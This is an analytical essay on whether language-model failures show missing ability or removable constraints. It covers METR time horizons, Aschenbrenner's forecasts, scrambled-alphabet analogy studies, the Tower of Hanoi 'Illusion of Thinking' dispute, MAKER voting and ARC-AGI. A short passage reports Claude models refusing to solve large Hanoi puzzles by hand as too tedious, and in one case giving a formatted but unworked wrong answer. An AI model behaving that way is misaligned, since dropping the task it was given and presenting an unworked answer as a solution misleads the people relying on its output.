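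METR's tasks also provide little evidence about whether an agent can use a computer as an office worker does. They include no meetings and no colleagues who misunderstand a message. To test that part of the forecast, an examiner would have to give an agent an ordinary employee's accounts and software, several weeks of loosely specified work, and a manager who doesn't know whether the worker is a person or a program.

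A model may also fail because of the setup, and METR takes steps to prevent this. Before an evaluation, its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness for it and fix errors unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and check afterwards whether it had enough tokens to finish. An advocate can still claim that a better harness exists, but not that nobody tried to find one. METR's time horizon estimates also depend on its tasks and software. When it changed both for version 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. A forecast based on a time horizon therefore has to specify the version used to measure it.

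The record so far on the losing outcome is mixed. Agents can already complete software tasks lasting several hours, so if "merely" means "able only to chat", that outcome has not happened in software. But these agents are not yet the colleagues Aschenbrenner described. He named a clear success and a clear failure but did not describe the wide range of outcomes between them. Suppose that at the end of 2027 agents do excellent work on well-specified programming jobs but need close supervision for everything else. Advocates would call that a near miss or a partial success, sceptics would call it a failure, and the essay gives no criterion for deciding between them.

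People who have checked the essay's record agree that this part is hard to grade. Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, compared its estimates with public data up to June 2025 and found that they "mostly check out". He also asked readers to look for errors in particular sections, including the one on unhobbling. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open (including AGI by 2027) and two as too early to judge. It also states what evidence would change each verdict, which is more than Aschenbrenner did for the gap between a chatbot and a colleague.

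### How much better is "somewhat better"?

Aschenbrenner writes that developers will probably need "somewhat better base models than GPT-4" to build the remote worker, though perhaps not that much better. This weakens the link between the remote worker and latent ability. He puts no number on "somewhat". In the same chapter, he forecasts that effective compute for base models will grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which he expects to bring a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

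If remote workers arrive on time, they will run on models that have had far more training than GPT-4. Their success would confirm his forecast about what AI can do in 2027, but not his claim that GPT-4 already had most of the intelligence and lacked only the means to use it. A sceptic who thinks GPT-4 was simply not clever enough would also expect a much more heavily trained model to do better. If remote workers do not arrive, Aschenbrenner can say that the base models were not quite good enough. The clause protects the claim about GPT-4 in both cases, but the forecast still fails if remote workers don't arrive by its date, whatever the cause.

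He could have closed the gap by making the claim about GPT-4 alone. METR's three figures all concern one base model, whose score rose from 5 percent to nearly 40 as the add-ons improved. Someone with access to the original GPT-4 could run it again on the same tasks with the best harness, tools and prompts of 2026, then repeat the test with further post-training to separate the effects of the two kinds of add-on. An advocate who believes that most of GPT-4's failures came from constraints should expect it to pass most of the tasks it failed in 2024, for a score of roughly 70 percent or more. A sceptic would expect the score to level off not far above 40.

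## Letter-string analogies with a scrambled alphabet

Researchers have already run a small experiment of this kind on GPT-4, using letter puzzles in place of agent tasks. They wanted to know whether language models can reason by analogy, which means seeing how two things are related and carrying the relation over to something else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the puzzles as a simple setting for studying how people do this. Here is an easy one:

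a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m. In the first half, the last letter gives way to the next letter of the alphabet, so the solver does the same to l. A scrambled version begins by giving the solver a new alphabet. Its first thirteen letters are

x y l k w b f z t n j r q

and the other thirteen are

a h v g m u o p d i c s e

The solver then gets a puzzle:

b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ?

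In this alphabet, n comes straight after t, so the last letter has again moved forward one place. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver using the ordinary alphabet would see t move back six places to n, but could not move c back six places because only two letters come before it.

### The claim and the drop in scores

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. It also scored above the average of 40 students on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing, although the best student got every grid right. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that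 GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on familiar material, since the ordinary alphabet appears in order throughout its training text. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had described a way to check, which is to change the conditions of a familiar task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9, and see whether the score drops. A drop suggests that the model's method depends on the usual conditions and isn't general. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied this test to letter strings with the scrambled alphabet above, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every kind of puzzle.

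Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made the test more systematic. They built 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and two more from non-letter symbols. They gave 14 puzzles to each of 136 people recruited online, and a larger set of the same kind to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models' scores fell when letters moved and fell further with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

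They anticipated the objection that the models did not understand what a new alphabet was, so they asked the models which letter came after or before a given one. For pairs affected by the scrambling, GPT-4 named the next letter almost every time and the previous letter about 97 percent of the time. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82 percent of the time, so the objection is partly valid for the older model.

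### Counting as the culprit

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had overlooked a different constraint, which is that language models are bad at counting along a list. They argued that a model has to do this to convert letters into positions in the scrambled alphabet and solve the puzzle. In Duhem's schema, they kept the claim that the model could reason by analogy and rejected an assumption about the test.

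They then tested the idea by giving GPT-4 an add-on that let it write and run computer code. They used Hodel and West's alphabet, with letters moving by one place in some puzzles and by two in others. Plain GPT-4 answered 600 puzzles, the version with code answered 120, and 196 people answered six each. The version with code did about as well as the people, while plain GPT-4 did far worse. The model wrote the code itself, and nobody had told it to use code for counting.

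In the preprint, the version with code got 70 of its 120 puzzles right, or 58 percent, and its mistakes clustered in a few kinds of puzzle. Each cell of this table covers ten puzzles, and the examples are in the ordinary alphabet.

| Change to find and apply | Wrong out of 10, steps of one | Wrong out of 10, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter (a b c d → a b c d e) | 0 | 9 |
| Move the last letter forward (a b c d → a b c e) | 0 | 1 |
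| Move the first letter back (b c d e → a c d e) | 2 | 2 |
| Drop a repeated letter (a b b c d → a b c d) | 1 | 1 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place (a b c w e → a b c d e) | 10 | 10 |
| Put the letters in order (a d c b e → a b c d e) | 7 | 7 |

The nine failures in the top row are good evidence for the counting explanation. On those puzzles GPT-4 wrongly took the step to be 1 without running code to measure it. On the tenth it ran code and got the answer right.

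The bottom two rows are harder to interpret. GPT-4 got 34 of those 40 puzzles wrong, but in 22 of the 34 its answer followed another rule that also fits the example. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be to sort the letters into the new alphabet's order or just to swap the second and fourth. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39 percent of human errors also followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 46 percent of the errors GPT-4 made with code.

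### What the code did

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) add two checks in the journal version, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. First, they gave the code-running model the same puzzles but told it not to run code. It scored 22.5 percent, against 21.7 percent for plain GPT-4, so the gain came from running code, not from any hidden instructions in that version. Second, they asked GPT-4 to reason in words before answering. This helped a little, but GPT-4 still scored well below both the people and the version with code.

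The other check is an independent test in the sense introduced earlier. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, with no analogy to solve. For distances between minus two and two, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random within that range.

Webb and colleagues' work answers the charge that counting was just a convenient excuse, because they named a constraint, predicted what would happen when they removed it, and found separate evidence that it existed. Because the first alphabet had been public before GPT-4's training data ended, they also repeated the code experiment with a new one and got nearly the same results.

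It is less clear whether counting was the only thing missing. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that solving the puzzle at the start of this section doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter, only seeing that n follows t and then finding what follows c. GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter, and all of Lewis and Mitchell's simple puzzles used steps of one. The missing skill must therefore have been noticing that two letters were neighbours, and a critic can fairly say that a test of analogy is meant to measure whether a model notices how two things are related.

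Webb and colleagues write that the model used code only to turn letters into positions. The one full answer in their preprint has the code doing more. The puzzle was q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ?, with a step of two. The work went as follows:

1. The model wrote code to look up the positions of the letters in the first half, counting from zero. The result was 12, 13, 14, 15 → 12, 13, 14, 17.
2. It concluded, in words, that the last letter had moved on by two places.
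3. It wrote more code, which added two to the position of f, looked up the letter there and put together the answer, k w b t.

GPT-4 found the rule itself, but it worked from a row of ordinary numbers. The alphabet was scrambled to remove its familiar order, but the code supplied another familiar order, that of the numbers. Lewis and Mitchell object that this goes against the spirit of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed so that arithmetic would play no part. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 thought of doing so without help.

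Both points are fair. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve many scrambled puzzles once it had a reliable way to restate them. It does not show that GPT-4 could reason about an unfamiliar order without one, which is what the critics had tested. An experimenter could test this more directly by adding a list of neighbours to the prompt ("n comes after t, s comes after c") and forbidding code. GPT-4 would then not need to count but would still have to work with the scrambled alphabet. If counting were the only difficulty, its score on steps of one should rise to about the human level.

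Lewis and Mitchell's second paper also contains a result that counting does not explain. They took the digit matrices on which GPT-3 had beaten the students and moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place in the grid. People scored 72 percent on the original grids and 77 percent on the new ones, while GPT-4 fell from 81 percent to 48 percent. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a trial grid. An advocate could suggest, perhaps rightly, that a model trained to continue text from left to right struggles with a gap in the middle, but this is a second constraint and would need its own test. The 2025 reply does not discuss the moved gap.

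Another of their results favours the models. When they replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, GPT-4's score hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it could handle only familiar material. On letter puzzles that needed one extra step, such as going from letters to numbers, people averaged only 36 percent and GPT-3 33 percent.

### When it is fair to blame something else

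The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give a general account of such disputes. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model's failure on a test always means that it lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. To blame a feature of the test instead, they require two things:

- The feature must really lower performance.
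- It must be conceptually independent of the ability in question.

Their example comes from Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), which compares two ways of testing whether a model knows English grammar. One is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The other is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to them, without asking it anything. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so asking the question lowers performance. Answering it also takes an ability separate from grammatical knowledge, since people can speak grammatically without being able to judge sentences on request.

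Hu and Frank predicted that if the extra demands of a test hide an ability, they should hide it more in weaker models, as they do in younger children. The gap between the two methods should then narrow as models get larger and train for longer. They found this pattern with open models on four kinds of task, including Webb and colleagues' digit matrices. On the matrices, however, the easier method was to choose from a list of answers. A model without the ability will sometimes choose correctly by chance, so part of the gap may come from guessing rather than hidden ability. The comparison of grammatical sentences does not have this problem, because guessing scores 50% with both methods.

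The letter puzzles meet the first requirement, because GPT-4's score rose sharply when it could run code. The second is in dispute. Millière and Rathkopf side cautiously with Webb and colleagues, saying that even people must keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, and that this may be harder for a model than for a person who can look back at the list. This explanation works for steps of two, but with steps of one there is hardly anything to track.

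The second requirement can also be stretched. Anyone can describe an ability narrowly enough to exclude whatever the model got wrong. An advocate may say that counting, spotting neighbours and finding the gap in a grid are all separate from analogy, until "analogy" refers only to the part the model can do. Hu and Frank acknowledge that psychologists have no precise definition of a task demand. Critics can stretch the definition of an ability in the other direction by insisting that it includes doing the task the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", and argue that a method should be judged by whether it is general, not by whether people use it.

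Millière and Rathkopf also suggest looking inside the system and calling a failure auxiliary if its cause lies in parts that play no role when the system succeeds. This is a better standard than intuition, but it requires knowing which parts those are, and outsiders don't know that for GPT-4. Researchers can look inside openly available models. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models (2025)* attributes the poor generalisation of such models to a lack of reusable abstract concepts, and reports that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B on letter strings fell as the alphabet moved further from the ordinary one. If that holds more widely, trouble with counting does not fully explain the failures.

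Without such evidence, the practical safeguard is to say what an ability includes before seeing the results. In their 2022 paper, Webb and colleagues had described letter strings as a test of "re-representation", or redescribing a problem until the analogy becomes visible. This helps their case, since GPT-4 did redescribe the problem, but it also makes it harder for them to blame the failure without code on counting alone.

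### An older argument of the same form

Linguists have argued over this for decades. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says and understands. English grammar seems to allow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", yet hardly anyone can follow it. On Chomsky's view, speakers know the grammar but lack the memory to apply it to such sentences. Critics complained that this let linguists keep any theory of competence by blaming conflicting evidence on performance. The sociolinguist William Labov wrote that linguists had mainly used the distinction to exclude inconvenient data.

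Some linguists have also used the distinction between competence and performance against language models, dismissing their fluent output as mere performance that reveals nothing about competence. Millière (2024) describes this view in *Language Models as Models of Language* and thinks the dismissal may be premature. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily separate competence from performance when a model succeeds but seldom when it fails. An advocate of unhobbling can make the opposite mistake by treating every success as proof of competence and every failure as merely bad performance.

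Claims about babies have the same problem. Infants of six to nine months look toward objects that someone names, long before they can say the names. Psychologists reasonably infer that they understand some words but can't yet speak them. But if a baby who passes a test has the knowledge, and a baby who fails also has it but can't show it, nothing a baby does could count against the claim.

Psychologists answered by using tests whose two conditions differed in the disputed ability and in as little else as possible. In the 1980s Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backward toward a box. The babies looked longer when the screen swung all the way over, as if through the hidden box, than when it stopped where the box should be. Because the babies might have just liked the bigger movement, the researchers repeated both movements with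 the box out of the way, and the babies no longer looked longer at the full swing. Critics continued to dispute what longer looking means, but they could do so by running further controls.

The same remedy works for language models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. His result is easier to interpret than the one with code because he made one specific change, which gave the models help the people had already received, whereas the participants in the letter-string study could not run programs.

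### Newer models

Much of the discussion still rests on results from old models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy (2026)*, a review from May 2026, relies on Lewis and Mitchell's scores for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning (2025)* uses the same results to argue that models have trouble with abstraction and redescribing a problem.

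Results from newer models are scattered and hard to compare. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit (2026)*, two small open models largely solved ordinary-alphabet puzzles in which the last letter moves forward, once they had seen two examples. They did worse when the first letter moved back. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma, got the changed letter right only 24 percent of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Unfamiliar letter order can't explain these errors, because the puzzles used the ordinary alphabet.

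Reasoning models do much better on other analogy tests. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models (2025)* reports scores between 83 and 91 percent on its analogy questions, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B highest. Those questions don't use letter strings, so the scores don't show how the models would do with a scrambled alphabet. The coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark are more similar, and *ARCANA (2026)* compares them to letter-string analogies in two dimensions.

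Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for future work, and testing one would take little effort. The test would give a current reasoning model the scrambled and symbol alphabets and the grids with moved gaps, without letting it run code, and compare it with people who had the same instructions. If the model failed, trouble with counting would be a weak explanation unless it also failed to say how far apart two letters were. If it succeeded, that would refute the claim that no language model can do these puzzles unaided, but, as with Aschenbrenner's remote worker, it would not settle what GPT-4 could do.

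## The Tower of Hanoi and the limit on output length

GPT-4's trouble with counting interested few people outside the field. A far more public dispute began in June 2025 over the output limit, a constraint that anyone can check with a little arithmetic.

The dispute concerned an old puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then

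M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Each move is easy, but a player who writes out the solution has to get all of them right.

### Where the models failed

The Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models. They preferred puzzles to published maths tests because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and because models may have seen the test questions during training. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order.

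"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 alongside the standard model DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could produce up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves, and any illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored about zero, even when the standard models had extra attempts to equalise total computation. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18 percent of attempts at eight disks but collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought,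 although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked the method. They added pseudocode for the recursive procedure described above to the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. The result was the same for Checker Jumping, but it is weaker evidence there. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode tells the model to try the possible moves and back up from dead ends, so the model still has to search.

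"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that large reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. It also acknowledges that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the result as more evidence for what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He called it "truly embarrassing" that language models can't reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, and thought it very unlikely that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI. He also quoted Mirzadeh, who stressed the test with the pseudocode and said that the models' process was "not logical and intelligent".

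Marcus granted that many people also fail with eight disks, but he argued that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that AGI should combine that reliability with human adaptiveness. That is a reasonable goal, but whether a model is reliable is a different question from whether it reasons as well as people do. A model that makes mistakes in long lists, as people do, may be less reliable than we want a computer to be without being worse than people at reasoning.

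### Boats that could not cross

Critics soon found an error in the River Crossing puzzles. Apple's researchers had used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs of actors and agents. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that such a puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs. He credited Anthropic's Claude Opus model with most of the writing.

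This objection is to the assumption about scoring, one of the four listed earlier for a failed test, and it doesn't depend on latent ability. No model, whatever its latent ability, could have produced a correct list of crossings, so those failures are not evidence for either side. Lawsen also claims that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles had no solution, but he doesn't quote any answer in which a model recognised this.

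In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and one model typically went wrong at about the fourth, so the output limit can't explain that failure.

Lawrence Chan, who had worked on METR's time-horizon measurements, re-ran some of Apple's tests and criticised the study in a long reply, but one of his observations supports it. Models seemed to do much better with three pairs when he used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the chain of thought had not reached it. Chan took this as a sign that the models had memorised the solution, which is what Marcus would expect.

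### How many disks fit

Lawsen's other main objection does concern a constraint. He argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because of limits on the length of the answer, not because they couldn't reason. Using OpenAI's tokenizer, he counted about 10 tokens for each move. With Apple's cap of 64,000 tokens, a complete answer fits if

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) ≤ 64,000.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Fits within 64,000? |
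|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

If the output limit explained the failures, they would therefore begin at 13 disks. Instead, performance collapsed at seven or eight, even though a model could have written out the whole eight-disk answer 25 times before reaching the limit. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called the explanation a "partial truth" for this reason, and Lawsen himself noted that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks from the revised paper, and the collapse remained. The simple version of the explanation spread nevertheless. Willison, who had skimmed Apple's paper, described puzzles that grow until models "run out of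 output tokens".

An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment matched the data much better. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far at every step of its thinking. A solution with *M* moves would then take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + *M*) = 5*M*(*M* + 1) tokens, which is 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. Models would therefore fail from seven disks, almost exactly where the models Apple tested did. But readers who looked at what the models wrote pointed out that the assumption was false, and that with many disks the models go straight to the final list. Lawsen corrected the mistake and moved the old calculation to an appendix.

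In the corrected version, Lawsen suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon, "whether due to actual token limits or perceived ones". This is harder to refute than the old explanation, because a perceived limit, unlike an actual one, is not a fixed number. It is still testable, because a model that chooses to stop early will usually leave signs of that in its answer.

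### Reading what the models wrote

There are such signs. Lawsen quotes someone else's replication, in which the model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Chan ran the puzzle with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a manual solution would take too many tokens and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced a wrong answer in the required format without working it out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt a manual solution and described the ten-disk puzzle as "extremely tedious and error prone".

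This is independent evidence for the revised explanation at nine disks and above. It also explains the shorter chains of thought near the collapse, which Shojaee and colleagues had taken as a sign of a fundamental limit. Chan thought they had probably not read enough of their own transcripts.

The limit on output length does not explain the failures at seven and eight disks, where the collapse began. On the eight-disk puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Chan reported that models gave up only at nine or more disks.

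Models might also make occasional random slips, which matter more in longer lists. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability *q*, whatever came before. It would solve the seven-disk puzzle with probability *q*¹²⁷ and the eight-disk puzzle with probability *q*²⁵⁵, which is almost exactly the square of the first. According to Marcus, Claude got less than 80 percent right at seven disks and almost nothing at eight. The square of 80 percent is 64 percent, so a constant rate of slips would produce a much gentler decline. Shojaee and colleagues also set DeepSeek-R1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The model still collapsed, one disk earlier than before.

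The error rate therefore seems to rise as the puzzle gets longer, perhaps because the model loses track of where the disks are. Chan granted that there may be a real limit on how many steps a model can carry out by hand, but said this is very different from claiming that models can't reason in a general way. He added that he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a script instead. He was not surprised that the pseudocode made no difference, because the models already knew the method.

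Chan is probably right about the pseudocode. If the models knew the method and still failed, their failure doesn't show that they misunderstood the puzzle. But an advocate of unhobbling also can't say that they only lacked the explanation Apple supplied.

Chan also wrote that he might accept that language models have fundamental limits if, for instance, their reliability stopped improving far below human level. He gave no number or date, but people could observe such a plateau.

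### Asking for a program

Lawsen tried another way around the length limit. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. A list of the moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

His prompt removed the length limit without supplying the method. But it also removed the part of the task at which the models had failed, because the computer makes the moves when it runs a program. The solution is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues say that models have probably seen it in training. The test confirms that the models could produce the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they could have followed it for 255 moves, which was the harder thing to explain.

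A model with a code interpreter could also run its own program. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to study the reasoning rather than the answer. They compared a model that uses code to a student who complains about having to do integration by hand when software can do it. Chan asked why anyone should judge a language model without tools when even ordinary chatbots come with them. This is the same disagreement as the one over GPT-4 and the scrambled alphabet. A test should allow tools if its purpose is to decide whether to use a chatbot for a job, but not if its purpose is to find out what the model can do unaided.

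Marcus counted success with code as "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as code. In the earlier article, he had also written that models don't write code reliably, so success and failure with code both support his general view. His narrower claim, that models can't reliably solve these puzzles without code, can still turn out false, but he has an excuse there too. If a bigger model succeeds, he says, the cause may be real improvement or special training on that problem, and from outside "we can never know which". A sceptic who relies on that excuse should have to back it with the same kind of independent test as an advocate. For example, an examiner could change the puzzle so that a memorised solution would be useless.

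### A million moves, one at a time

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a complete solution for 20 disks. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and built a harness called MAKER around it. It works as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the rules, the current position of all the disks and the last move. The model returns only the next move and the position that results.
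2. The harness throws away any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long and malformed answers were more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking the same question until one answer is ahead of every other by three votes.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh call, which sees nothing of the earlier steps.

The voting matters because the task allows no mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is right. If all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer gets ahead by *k* votes first with probability

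1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The chance of completing a million steps without an error is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of about a million. The model's short answers were wrong about once in a thousand times, so a system that asked once per step would have essentially no chance of finishing. If the system repeated each question until one answer led by two votes, its chance would be about 35 percent. With a lead of three votes, it would be about 99.9 percent.

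The formula assumes that errors are independent, but on a few steps they were not. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and so moved a disk illegally.

MAKER did supply the solution method in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues included the method to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They note that models most often suggest this strategy when they aren't given one.

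Supplying the method alone had not helped the models Apple tested, which suggests that most of MAKER's gain came from splitting up the work and voting. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models and different rules. To follow Apple's recursive pseudocode, a model has to remember which parts of which smaller puzzles it has finished, whereas MAKER's rule requires only the last move and the current position, both of which the harness supplies.

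Meyerson and colleagues also found that when a model saw only one step at a time, its error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks. This supports the idea that the long answer itself causes much of the trouble. A more direct check would give one of Apple's models MAKER's rule and ask it to write down the position after every move, in a single answer with no voting. At eight disks, such an answer should fit easily within 64,000 tokens. If the model succeeded, its earlier failures came from lacking a reliable record of where the disks were. If it still failed around move 50, the record was not enough, and MAKER's success depended on splitting the task or voting.

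Meyerson and colleagues draw the larger conclusion that today's language models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for far more ambitious systems. That is an unhobbling claim in nearly Aschenbrenner's words, and their experiment doesn't support it. The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide into steps, since each move depends only on the last one and the current position. They also decided in advance what counted as a step. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which important problems can be divided this way.

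Their preliminary work on multiplication supports the claim slightly more, because the models proposed how to split each problem themselves. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95 percent with six digits. Long multiplication is also a familiar method, so a harder test would use a problem whose steps no textbook describes.

### Newer models and shorter questions

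Some people reported successes past the point of collapse even in 2025. Marcus had seen a report that OpenAI's o3-pro could sometimes solve at least one of Apple's puzzles. In the comments under his first article, one reader said Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight disks, and another said a chatbot had solved nine and animated the solution. These were isolated attempts, and the chatbot may well have used code for the animation.

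Researchers in 2026 have asked for shorter answers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a prompt for a ten-disk puzzle that supplies a rule for finding each move and asks for only the first 30. It also scrambles the disks' labels, so that the smallest is number 0 and the next smallest is number 7. At 10 tokens a move, the answer takes about 300 tokens, so the output limit can't explain a failure. A sceptic also can't easily attribute a success to memorising the list of moves. *LEAD* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a position partway through the game and tells it not to solve the whole puzzle.

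Both prompts avoid the ambiguity in the 2025 debate by leaving out the long answer. Success on either would show that a 2026 model can follow the rules for a short stretch, but not whether it could write out all 1,023 moves for ten disks, which the models Apple tested failed to do.

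## ARC-AGI scores with and without added software

The Tower of Hanoi dispute was partly about whether a model should have a computer to make the moves for it. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, have faced the same question since 2024. They have more evidence for answering it, because people have run many models on their puzzles both with and without added software.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. In the accompanying paper, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, since a program can become very good at one game through practice alone. Every ARC-AGI puzzle is therefore different and comes with only a few examples. The solver needs only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

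One public ARC-AGI training puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that any black area completely enclosed by green is yellow. The solver must infer the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind from March 2025.

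### Eight thousand programs for one puzzle

In June 2024 language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "even children can do them but LLMs cannot". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought he could do better with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method he built in six days:

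1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand.
2. It writes about 5,000 Python programs, each a guess at the rule.
3. A computer runs the programs on the example grids. GPT-4o sees what the 12 most promising failures produced and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that reproduce every example vote on the answer, and the three most popular answers go in as the submission.

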